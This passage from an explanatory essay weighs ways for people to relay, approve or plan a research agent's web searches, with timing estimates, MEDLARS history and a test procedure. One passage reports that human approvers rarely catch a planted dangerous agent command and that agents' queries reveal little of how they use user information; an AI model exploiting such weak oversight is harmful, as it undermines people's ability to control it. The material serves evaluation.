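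| MiroThinker on BrowseComp | 103 | 26 | About 82 minutes | 52 hours |

The look-up resembles what a chat assistant does. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and both sent their queries one at a time. The other two rows use the SearchAtlas medians and count every point in the graph as a search. If three of the points are not searches, the labour is two minutes less.

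The GPT-5 run takes more than three times as much labour as the look-up but less waiting. In the MiroThinker run, the searches take 69 of the 82 minutes. One more round would add half a minute of work but two hours of waiting. If the person stays at the screen throughout, *w* is close to zero and even the MiroThinker run fits into an afternoon.

The GPT-5 and MiroThinker rows are lower bounds, because they assume that the model sent each query as soon as it had the results that query needed. Nobody knows which queries were independent until the run is over, and the model may hold a query back because an earlier one might make it unnecessary. If the model sent one query per round, the GPT-5 run would take about 25 minutes of labour and 42 hours of waiting, and the MiroThinker run two hours of labour and 206 hours of waiting. Real runs should fall between these figures and those in the table.

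A model can send every query that might be useful instead of holding some back, but then the person runs searches that turn out to be unnecessary. The GPT-5 runs by Lin and colleagues reached similar accuracy at three different widths, so they give a rough idea of how much time the extra searches take. The table below applies the same assumed times to those runs and counts opening a page as a search.

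| Calls per round | Calls | Batches | Labour | Waiting, at two hours per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 52 minutes | 89 hours |
| 3 | 45–60 | 15 | 38–48 minutes | 30 hours |
| 8 | 100–110 | 12 | 73–80 minutes | 25 hours |

Going from one call to three reduces both the waiting and the work. Going from three to eight saves about five hours of waiting but adds 25 to 42 minutes of work. The answer arrives sooner with eight calls than with three only if the person takes more than about 10 to 16 minutes to get to each batch.

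Google estimates that a typical research task takes 80 queries, which would take a person 53 minutes to run, not counting any overhead for rounds. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that labour would cost about $18, whereas Google expects the whole task to cost $1 to $3 when its agent does the searching.

### How long a search takes

Studies of human searching usually time people who write their own queries and judge the results, so they are only a rough check on the 40 seconds. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) timed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. On average, they took 29.3 seconds to issue a query, 6.3 seconds to judge an extract from a result, and 17.0 seconds to judge a web page. At those speeds, writing a query and judging five extracts would take about a minute.

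A person in a strict relay doesn't write queries or judge results but has to copy the results back. Forty seconds per search is therefore plausible, but it is still a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. The MiroThinker run would take 47 minutes at 20 seconds per search and 116 minutes at 60.

The 30-second overhead per round is harder to check. The Mechanical Turk workers took 8.3 seconds to give the system feedback, so 30 seconds may be too high for someone who stays at the screen, though it may be too low for someone who comes back after two hours and has to find their place. With the assumed figures, a round with one search takes 70 seconds, four or five times the typical gap between an agent's searches.

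Opening pages adds *P* × *p* to the labour, where *P* is the number of pages and *p* is the time to open one and copy its text. *LongSearchEval* (2026) tested 16 models on long web-search tasks. Depending on the model, the average per task was about 8 to 18 different pages opened and about 5,000 to 48,000 characters of text read (48,000 characters is roughly 8,000 words).

Estimates of *p* vary widely. According to *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016), people spent an average of 35.3 seconds on a page before returning to the search results. At that speed, 8 to 18 pages would take about 5 to 11 minutes. Most of that time was presumably spent reading, which a relay doesn't require. Participants in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of laborious web tasks such as putting together a furniture order within a budget, visited an average of 110 pages in 18 minutes,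 or about one every ten seconds. At that speed, 18 pages would take three minutes.

The extra rounds may take more time than the copying, because the model requests pages in a separate round after the search that found them. Runs in *LongSearchEval* averaged 18 to 36 rounds, depending on the model. At two hours per round, that would be 36 to 72 hours of waiting, even though the number of pages was modest.

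The person could avoid some of those rounds by opening the top two results of every search without being asked. For the MiroThinker run, opening about 200 pages this way would add between half an hour and two hours of labour, and many of the pages would be useless. This approach makes more sense for a run with few searches and a long wait between rounds.

### How long people keep going

Most web searchers stop after a few queries. Rao, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks*, examined a million Bing sessions. A session ended when the user closed the browser or did nothing for half an hour. Sessions averaged 3.05 different queries, or 2.19 if they were about software. Both averages are higher than the 1.7 queries per session in the older logs that Ning and colleagues cite, but the MiroThinker run would still require more than 30 times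 as many searches as an ordinary Bing session.

These averages reflect people's habits rather than their limits, since many sessions end once the person has found the answer. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports that few people go past the second page of results, and that some leave a results page on first impression without opening anything. In a relay, a person who did this could end a line of search that the model would have continued.

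People persist much longer when somebody has asked or paid them to. In *WideSearch* (2025), annotators answered questions that require collecting many facts into a table, spending an average of 2.33 hours and consulting 44 different pages per task. *Mind2Web 2* instructed participants to keep trying for at least 30 minutes before concluding that they had no clear path to the answer, and let them stop after an hour if they did have one. It is therefore reasonable to ask an employee to run a hundred searches, but few people would run that many out of curiosity.

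Even patient people may not have time to run the searches. *Evaluating the impact of MEDLINE filters on evidence retrieval*, a plan for a study of medical searching, cites research in which health professionals spent about half an hour on each topic in a laboratory, whereas physicians in practice had two minutes or less. At the assumed speeds, two minutes is enough for one batch of two searches, so a doctor between patients could not relay even the four-search look-up.

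The alternative to a relay may be a person searching alone, which can take even longer. In a test reported in *K-BrowseComp*, four native Korean speakers attempted 60 of its questions, with one person assigned to each question and a limit of 30 minutes. They could use ordinary search engines but no AI assistants. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on the other 44, which took 22 hours in total. GPT-5.5 got 26 of the same questions right, with a limit of ten searches per question.

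A person could relay ten searches in under 12 minutes, even at one per round. If the person could pass back everything the search service had given GPT-5.5, the relay would take less than half the time allowed for searching alone and would probably find more answers. The size of that advantage depends on the type of question, though. On the 30 questions that people had written, GPT-5.5 got 15 right and the Korean speakers got one. On the other 30, which an AI had written and which were kept only if two other models failed them, GPT-5.5 got 11 right and the Korean speakers got eight.

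The time limit also matters. *VeriWeb* (2025) gave five people 12 minutes per task, about as long as deep-research agents took, and they completed none of the tasks. The experts who wrote the reference answers usually worked in sessions of one to two hours. Tests with short limits show how slowly people search, but the same people might succeed with more time.

### When specialists ran the searches

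For more than twenty years, medical researchers relied on other people to run their computer searches. In the 1960s, the US National Library of Medicine built MEDLARS, a computerised index of medical articles. According to the library's *Images from the History of the Public Health Service*, MEDLARS became fully operational in 1964 and performed thousands of searches before online searching arrived in 1971.

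Zipser (1998), in *MEDLINE to PubMed and Beyond*, describes how the service worked. A librarian filled in a form of several pages for a doctor or researcher and mailed it to the library in Bethesda, Maryland. A trained analyst turned the request into a search, which the computer ran in a batch with others. About three weeks later the analyst received a printout and mailed it to the person who had asked.

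In the delay formula, *w* was at least three weeks. The three dependent searches in the lighthouse question would have taken more than two months, and the 26 rounds in the MiroThinker run would have taken about a year and a half. Users whose first search did not find what they needed had little reason to try again. On average, a MEDLARS search found about 58% of the relevant articles, and about half of the articles it returned were relevant.

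Zipser attributes the move to online searching to labour rather than delay. The service was so successful that the library would have needed more staff than it could hire. In 1967, the library began planning a system that would let users prepare searches online but not yet run them. A trial with about 100 journals showed that people could also search online, and the library opened its first online service, MEDLINE, in October 1971. By the end of 1972, about 150 libraries had access.

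Results now came back during the same sitting, but most users still needed someone else to run the search. Lacroix and Backus (2006), in *Organizing Electronic Information to Serve the Needs of Health Practitioners and Consumers*, explain that MEDLINE required leased lines and three weeks of training, so health professionals kept using the printed index for simple questions and asked a librarian to do extensive or complicated searches.

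This history suggests that an intermediary doesn't have to cause much delay. Turnaround fell from weeks to minutes even though a librarian still ran the searches, because the librarian could read the first results and try again immediately. The user had to reach the librarian only once per question instead of once per round. A person who runs a model's queries can get the same benefit by setting aside an hour and staying with the model until it finishes.

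By 2004, Lacroix and Backus note, most people searched for themselves instead of relying on intermediaries. In 1986 the library had released Grateful Med, a program that let people without training search MEDLINE from a personal computer, and it distributed more than 96,000 copies. Some librarians worried that physicians would search badly. In 1997 the library made searching free on the web through PubMed, and use rose from 7 million searches that year to 2.7 million a day in 2004.

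That increase of about 140 times can't be attributed to removing the librarian, because the price fell to zero and the general public gained access at the same time. Still, it fits the prediction drawn from Gwern's essay that people will abandon the slower arrangement once they can. The comparison is less useful for judging quality, because a MEDLARS analyst decided how to search, and in a relay the model does that.

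### What a skilled searcher adds and a tired one drops

A skilled person can improve on the strict relay by using knowledge the model lacks. When PubMed opened, for example, novices typed simple keywords, while experienced librarians used its advanced features and standard subject headings to make searches more precise or more complete. Someone with that training could rewrite a model's query to suit the database, as long as they told the model what they had changed.

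People are also good at using live websites. *Mind2Web 2* compared human participants with ten AI systems in the spring of 2025. Most of the systems did worse on tasks whose answers change over time, such as whether a hotel has a room on a given date, but people did about as well or better on those tasks than on the others. People completed 54% of the tasks they attempted without error, against 28% for the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, although they attempted only 30 of the tasks. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the gap in overall success is out of date. A person can still help a model that has only a search tool by setting the filters on a booking site or reading a chart.

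The same participants made mistakes, seemingly because the tasks were tedious. Their most common error was to break a condition stated in the task. One person, asked for datasets from American universities, included one from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada. When the task was to find news articles that met subtle requirements, every participant overlooked something, while most of the AI systems did better. A strict relay avoids many of these errors because the model checks the conditions, but they return if the person starts filtering the results to save copying.

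Hurrying also changes how people search. In a laboratory study co-written by Leif Azzopardi of the University of Glasgow, about half of the 43 participants had only five minutes to search for each topic. They sent queries faster than those without a limit, but they viewed fewer documents per query and didn't look as far down the results. A hurried person in a relay might likewise run every query on the list but read fewer of the pages. The model would then get less evidence from each search, even though all the searches had been run.

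Small mistakes matter more in a long chain of searches. *Mind2Web 2* gives a rough estimate of how often a careful person makes them. An evaluator who knew the tasks well made 720 yes-or-no checks of AI answers and got 27 wrong, or 3.75%. Suppose a person in a relay spoiled the same share of searches, at random, by pasting the wrong text or leaving out the line that mattered. A chain of three searches would then have no spoiled searches 89% of the time, and a chain of 26 would have none 37% of the time. Copying is probably easier than checking answers, and the model might notice some mistakes and ask again, so the real losses could be much smaller. However, the evaluator's rate is an average over the whole job, and a person may well do worse by the ninetieth search of an afternoon.

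## Choosing an arrangement and testing it

A person usually helps more by working on the question and the plan than on individual queries. Where the rules allow it, the best arrangement is therefore for a person to settle the question and plan and for software to run the searches, on the live web or in a fixed collection of documents. A person relaying queries is a reasonable substitute when a task needs only a few rounds. Anyone with a regular workload can test this on their own tasks, using software for most of them and having people relay queries for only a sample.

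### Six ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Rounds that wait for the person | Person's labour | What the person sees | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, one query at a time | All | Running every search | Every query and result | Time |
| Relay, in batches | All, but there are fewer | Running every search, including some unnecessary ones | Every query and result | Effort on wasted searches |
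| Person approves queries, software runs them | All | Reading every query | Every query | Time, and attention as approvals pile up |
| Person settles the question and plan only | One or two, at the start | A few minutes | The plan and the answer | The chance to correct a run midway |
| Agent searches an offline collection freely | None | Building and updating the collection | The collection and the answer | Anything nobody collected, and recent changes |
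| Person runs short programs | One per program | Starting each program and copying its output | The program and its output | Results the program leaves out |

If a person only approves queries, they no longer have to copy anything, but the agent still has to wait for them, and people approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a better test is to plant a dangerous one. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

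These figures come from a company testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to protect. But a search query that leaks information is harder to recognise than a command that deletes files, so people approving queries may well do no better. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

A person also learns little from the queries about how the agent is using what it knows about them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, ran agents on pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant fact about the user. They measured how clearly the agents' outputs for the two prompts diverged in the expected direction, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The final recommendations scored 0.83 and the search requests only 0.15. The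 gap is large, but the exact values are uncertain because language models did the scoring and could not classify about a third of the report comparisons.

### Searching a fixed collection

The experiments on BrowseComp-Plus show that an agent can work from an offline collection when it contains the answer. But the people who built that collection knew the answers and made sure to include the supporting documents. In ordinary use, somebody has to gather the documents before knowing which ones matter, and the BrowseComp-Plus scores don't measure how much worse the agent does as a result.

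*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of gathering them. One agent browses the web, takes notes and archives the pages. A second agent, without web tools, then writes the report using only that archive. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the system got 68.0% right with GPT-5, compared with 54.9% for OpenAI's own setup. The setups differ in many ways, so the archive alone may not explain the gain. The result does suggest that an agent can do well without web access while writing if an earlier stage has searched thoroughly. That earlier stage still needs dependent searches on the live web, so somebody has to decide who or what to trust with them.

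A collection also goes out of date. A person could relay only the queries that need a live site, such as those about today's prices, while the agent searches the collection for everything else.

### Running a short program instead of a query

A model can also write a short program that carries out several steps and returns only selected results. If one program could chain all the searches a question needs, a person would have to run it only once. The system in *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its programs combine retrieving documents, filtering and reranking them, extracting passages and removing duplicates, but the model still reads each program's output before writing the next.

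A program's steps depend on each other, but its searches generally don't. The system's instructions tell the model to search for details about a candidate only after it has seen that candidate. For the lighthouse question, the first program could search for the designer and extract the best passages, but the search for Tarrant's school would have to wait for the second program. A program that ran all three searches would need a component to pick out "Isobel Tarrant" and insert the name into the next query. If the component picked the wrong name, every later search would be wasted before anyone noticed.

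Qian and colleagues compared this program-writing agent with one that used the same search components but sent queries to a fixed pipeline. On average across five models, the program-writing agent answered 55.45% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, and the query-writing agent answered 47.90%. A third agent could use the same five operations but had to call operations that depended on each other in separate rounds. It scored 48.12%. Each agent could make up to 50 decisions.

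The benefit disappeared when agents were limited to ten decisions. On 128 questions with Qwen3.8-Flash, the program-writing agent scored 35% under that limit and the query-writing agent scored 39%, a difference that could be chance. With limits of 30 to 50 decisions, the program-writing agent led by 12 to 13 points. Qwen3.8-Flash also gained the most in the main test, where the other four models gained between 4 and 7 points. Writing programs therefore doesn't let an agent finish a long search in a few rounds. In a relay, programs would mainly save copying, and the person would need software to run them. Qian and colleagues' programs can't import other code, open files or use the network except through the search operations, which is a sensible restriction for anyone trying this.

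Their preliminary experiment suggests that a person relaying search results may add several rounds of work by pasting the wrong paragraph from the right page. In runs of the query-writing agent, 42.7% of the passages that supported an answer never reached the model because the pipeline retrieved the right page but returned a different passage. In 30 cases where a set of results had omitted every available supporting passage, the experimenters replaced a returned passage with a supporting one from the same page. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and the average number of later search rounds fell from 10.7 to 3.9. The gain in accuracy came entirely from one of the two groups of questions, but the number of rounds fell in both.

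### Which arrangement suits which task

| Task | If the model may search the live web | If it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | Let the agent search | Relay one query at a time |
| Survey with independent parts | Settle the question and plan, then let the agent search | Settle the question and plan, then relay in batches or use an offline collection |
| Long chained hunt | Let the agent search, with a high limit | Use an offline collection if it probably contains the answer; otherwise relay small batches in one sitting |

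Looking up a simple fact takes the person a few searches and a few minutes, so a more elaborate arrangement would help little. Approving the queries would take almost as much attention as running them.

A mistake about a survey's scope affects every part of it, so it is worth correcting before the searching starts. Suggesting queries in batches keeps the number of rounds low, but the person still has to run every search. An offline collection works well if the survey covers a well-defined literature that somebody can download in advance.

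A long chained search is the worst case for a relay, and it is also difficult for an offline collection because the person building it can't know where the chain will lead. If a relay is the only option, batches of about three queries, all run in one sitting, keep the delay down.

### What people contribute to a research agent

People often leave important information out of their first version of a question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three junior researchers to use a research agent for their own work for two weeks, rewriting any question until its answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. These rewrites added limits on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of the 176 cases, more precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Some added more than one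 kind. The participants shared only questions that had needed rewriting, so the study doesn't show how often a first attempt is good enough.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. With all three kinds removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. They marked each answer against the original question, so an agent could lose marks even if it answered the shortened question reasonably. But a user who leaves something out can also get a reasonable answer that doesn't meet their needs. The share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly, so the reports looked as well supported as before.

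One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved. The agents seldom asked what the user meant. Even when all three kinds of information were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 18% of cases and the other two agents in at most 2%.

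Someone relaying searches might notice this sort of mistake before the report arrives, because queries about lung bleeding would look wrong. Wen and colleagues found that when a question lacked scope, agents took fewer search terms from it and more from memory. Removing preferences had no significant effect on where the terms came from. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that queries reveal little about how an agent applies a user's circumstances, so a person watching the queries can catch a wrong topic more easily than a neglected preference.

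Asking the user questions before the search starts gives much of the benefit of asking throughout. In *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), seven models each wrote 100 reports without help and again with up to five chances to ask a simulated user for guidance. Guidance raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100. On a subset of 30 tasks, Feng and colleagues also allowed questions at only one stage. Planning was the best single stage for both Llama-4-Maverick and Gemini-2.5-Pro. A single question during planning gave Llama-4-Maverick about 90% of the gain from questions at every stage, and Gemini-2.5-Pro about 45%.

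The scores measure how closely a report matched a reference report that the simulated user could read. They therefore reflect alignment with a particular user's wishes, not factual accuracy. When two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, the score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, slightly less than with the simulated user. Guidance also made 19.9% of the reports worse, so a person should answer the questions that matter and leave the rest to the model.

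*Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes a case in which refining the question changed what an agent searched for. The agent had been looking for general advice for online creators, but after the refinement it searched for one platform's picture formats and its rules on health content.

People are less predictable when they choose among suggestions. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 computer scientists spent five weeks accepting or rejecting an agent's proposed changes to its reports, making 8,103 choices. They rejected suggestions most often for narrowing the scope too much, and also often for widening it unnecessarily. Five leading models predicted the choices little better than chance until they were given the person's earlier selections. Some participants also disagreed with their own past choices once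 their goals had changed. A model therefore can't reliably settle the scope by guessing what the person would say.

*Cocoa* (2024) compared an ordinary chat with a system that let people edit the agent's plan, take over steps and correct each step's output. In this controlled study, 16 researchers used both. They found the second system easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3, but ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. With the second system, they spent 34% of the session only inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat. The study used GPT-4o and didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it supports giving people control over the plan but doesn't show that this improves accuracy.

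Seven of the participants then used the system on their own projects for a week. They left most literature searching to the agent and kept strategic decisions, close reading and writing for themselves. This is almost the reverse of a strict relay, in which the person runs the searches the agent suggests.

An arrangement can also let the person interrupt when necessary. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets a user pause an agent, edit its plan and resume. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system with 15 frequent users, who rated its support for steering at 4.4 out of 5. The test had no comparison group, but one user complained of having to wait "dozens of minutes" for other agents to finish before making a request.

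Changing the question midway can also cause errors. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave small models a new question while they were working on an earlier one. The models sometimes found the evidence for the new question but answered the old one. For example, a user might ask which basketball team a player had joined, then ask how many countries the team had visited, and the model could still reply with the team's name. A standard search-trained model with 4 billion parameters got 36.6% of such questions right, and training on interruptions raised this to 44.6%. Larger models may handle interruptions better, but restating the whole question after changing it is easy.

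### A test procedure

1. Draw tasks at random from the past few months of real requests and keep the original wording. Benchmark questions leave nothing out, so they would hide the mistakes people make when asking. Before any runs, agree with the person who made each request what a correct answer must contain.

2. Run the agent freely with a generous limit. Record every query, result, page opened, round and time. Run it again on some of the tasks to find out how often it disagrees with itself, and run the model once without any search tool to see which questions it can answer from memory.

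3. Work out the dependent depth of each run from its log. Two people should mark some of the same runs, because hidden dependencies are easy to miss.

4. Rerun the tasks with limits on rounds and width, such as five rounds of three searches. State the limits in every message. The difference from the free runs shows what the limits themselves take away, with no person involved.

5. Have people relay a random subset under the same limits, using the same search engine. They should record when each batch arrives, when they start it and when they finish, as well as anything they skip or shorten. Any further difference from step 4 comes from the person or from chance.

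6. Have somebody who doesn't know which arrangement produced an answer mark them all. Compare accuracy task by task, and report labour and delay separately.

Two studies are useful models for the record-keeping. In *MERRIN* (2026), five students answered 50 questions by ordinary web search and recorded their time, the number of queries and every source they consulted. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), participants were told to use a stopwatch, have the search engine open already and work as fast as they could. Those instructions were meant to measure people's best time, but a relay trial should measure their usual time, including interruptions.

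### A worked example

The data in this example are invented. A policy team wants to know whether a relay limited to five rounds of three searches could replace its research agent. The team would accept an accuracy loss of less than 10 percentage points.

Both arrangements attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks on which they disagree show a difference. Let *b* be the share that only the free agent gets right and *c* the share that only the limited agent gets right. The loss is *d* = *b* − *c*, and the share on which they disagree is *p* = *b* + *c*. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is about

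*n* = (1.96√*p* + 0.84√(*p* − *d*²))² ÷ *d*²

Based on a small pilot, the team expects *b* to be 15% and *c* to be 5%. Then *d* is 0.10, *p* is 0.20, and *n* is 155. If the arrangements disagreed on 30% of tasks, the team would need about 230 tasks. If it gave each arrangement a different set of tasks, it would need roughly 290 in each set.

The team samples 160 tasks. Before looking at any results, somebody sorts the tasks by type using only their wording, because the team would have to sort future requests the same way.

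| Type of task | Tasks | Free agent correct | Limited agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 70 | 66 | 65 |
| Survey with independent parts | 60 | 46 | 43 |
| Long chained hunt | 30 | 16 | 4 |
| All | 160 | 128 | 112 |

The free agent alone is right on 24 tasks and the limited agent alone on 8, so the loss is 10 points. The 95% confidence interval is

*d* ± 1.96√((*p* − *d*²) ÷ *n*)

which runs from 3.2 to 16.8 points. The limits clearly reduce accuracy, but three quarters of the loss comes from the 30 chained hunts. On the other 130 tasks, the free agent alone is right on 11 and the limited agent alone on 7. The loss there is 3.1 points, with an interval from a gain of 3.3 to a loss of 9.5, which just rules out a loss of 10 points.

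People then relay 40 of those 130 tasks. They get 33 right, compared with 34 for the limited agent on the same tasks. Each task takes nine minutes of labour, and the answer arrives after three and a half hours on average, compared with six minutes for the free agent. Forty tasks are too few to show whether relaying changes accuracy, since the interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of about 13, but they are enough to measure the labour and to show how people go wrong. On three tasks the limited agent was right and the relay wrong, and each time the person had pasted the search engine's extract without opening the page.

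Based on these figures, the team could use the relay for quick facts and surveys if it can wait half a day and first tells people to open the pages. It should keep the agent for chained hunts, where each search depends on what the last one found. To be sure of the relay's accuracy, the team would need people to relay about 155 tasks, which would take about 23 hours of labour instead of six.

Real studies have the same limits. Qian and colleagues substituted omitted passages and found a gain of 9.1 points across all 55 pairs, but the interval ran from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 20.0. A trial with 20 or 30 tasks can reveal practical problems, but it can't show that a relay is as accurate as an agent.

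### Signs of failure

Some answers come from the model's memory even though it ran a few searches. A tester can find them by checking whether the words in each query appear in the user's question, the earlier queries or the earlier results, as Wen and colleagues did. Words found in none of these came from memory or inference. A remembered name can be a useful shortcut, so the tester also needs to check whether a later search confirmed it. A task is poor evidence for either arrangement if the model gave the same answer without any search tool.

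An answer can match the most distinctive clue and fail another that nobody checked. For each clue in the question, the log should contain a passage showing that the final candidate satisfies it. Before accepting the answer, a person can ask the model to list these passages and relay one more batch of queries for any clue that lacks one.

Near-duplicate queries are another sign. When a query in a relay gives the same results as an earlier one, the person can say so instead of pasting them again, and ask for a different approach. The log should still count the repeated search, since it took the person's time.

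A tired person may end a search before the model is ready to answer. The log should record who stopped each run and why, because otherwise a forced answer can look as if the model ended the search. Tired people also paste shorter texts, skip more pages and run fewer searches per task later in a session. Giving each person the tasks in a different random order helps separate the effects of tiredness from differences between tasks. If accuracy falls towards the end of a session, shorter sessions may help more than a better model or a higher limit.
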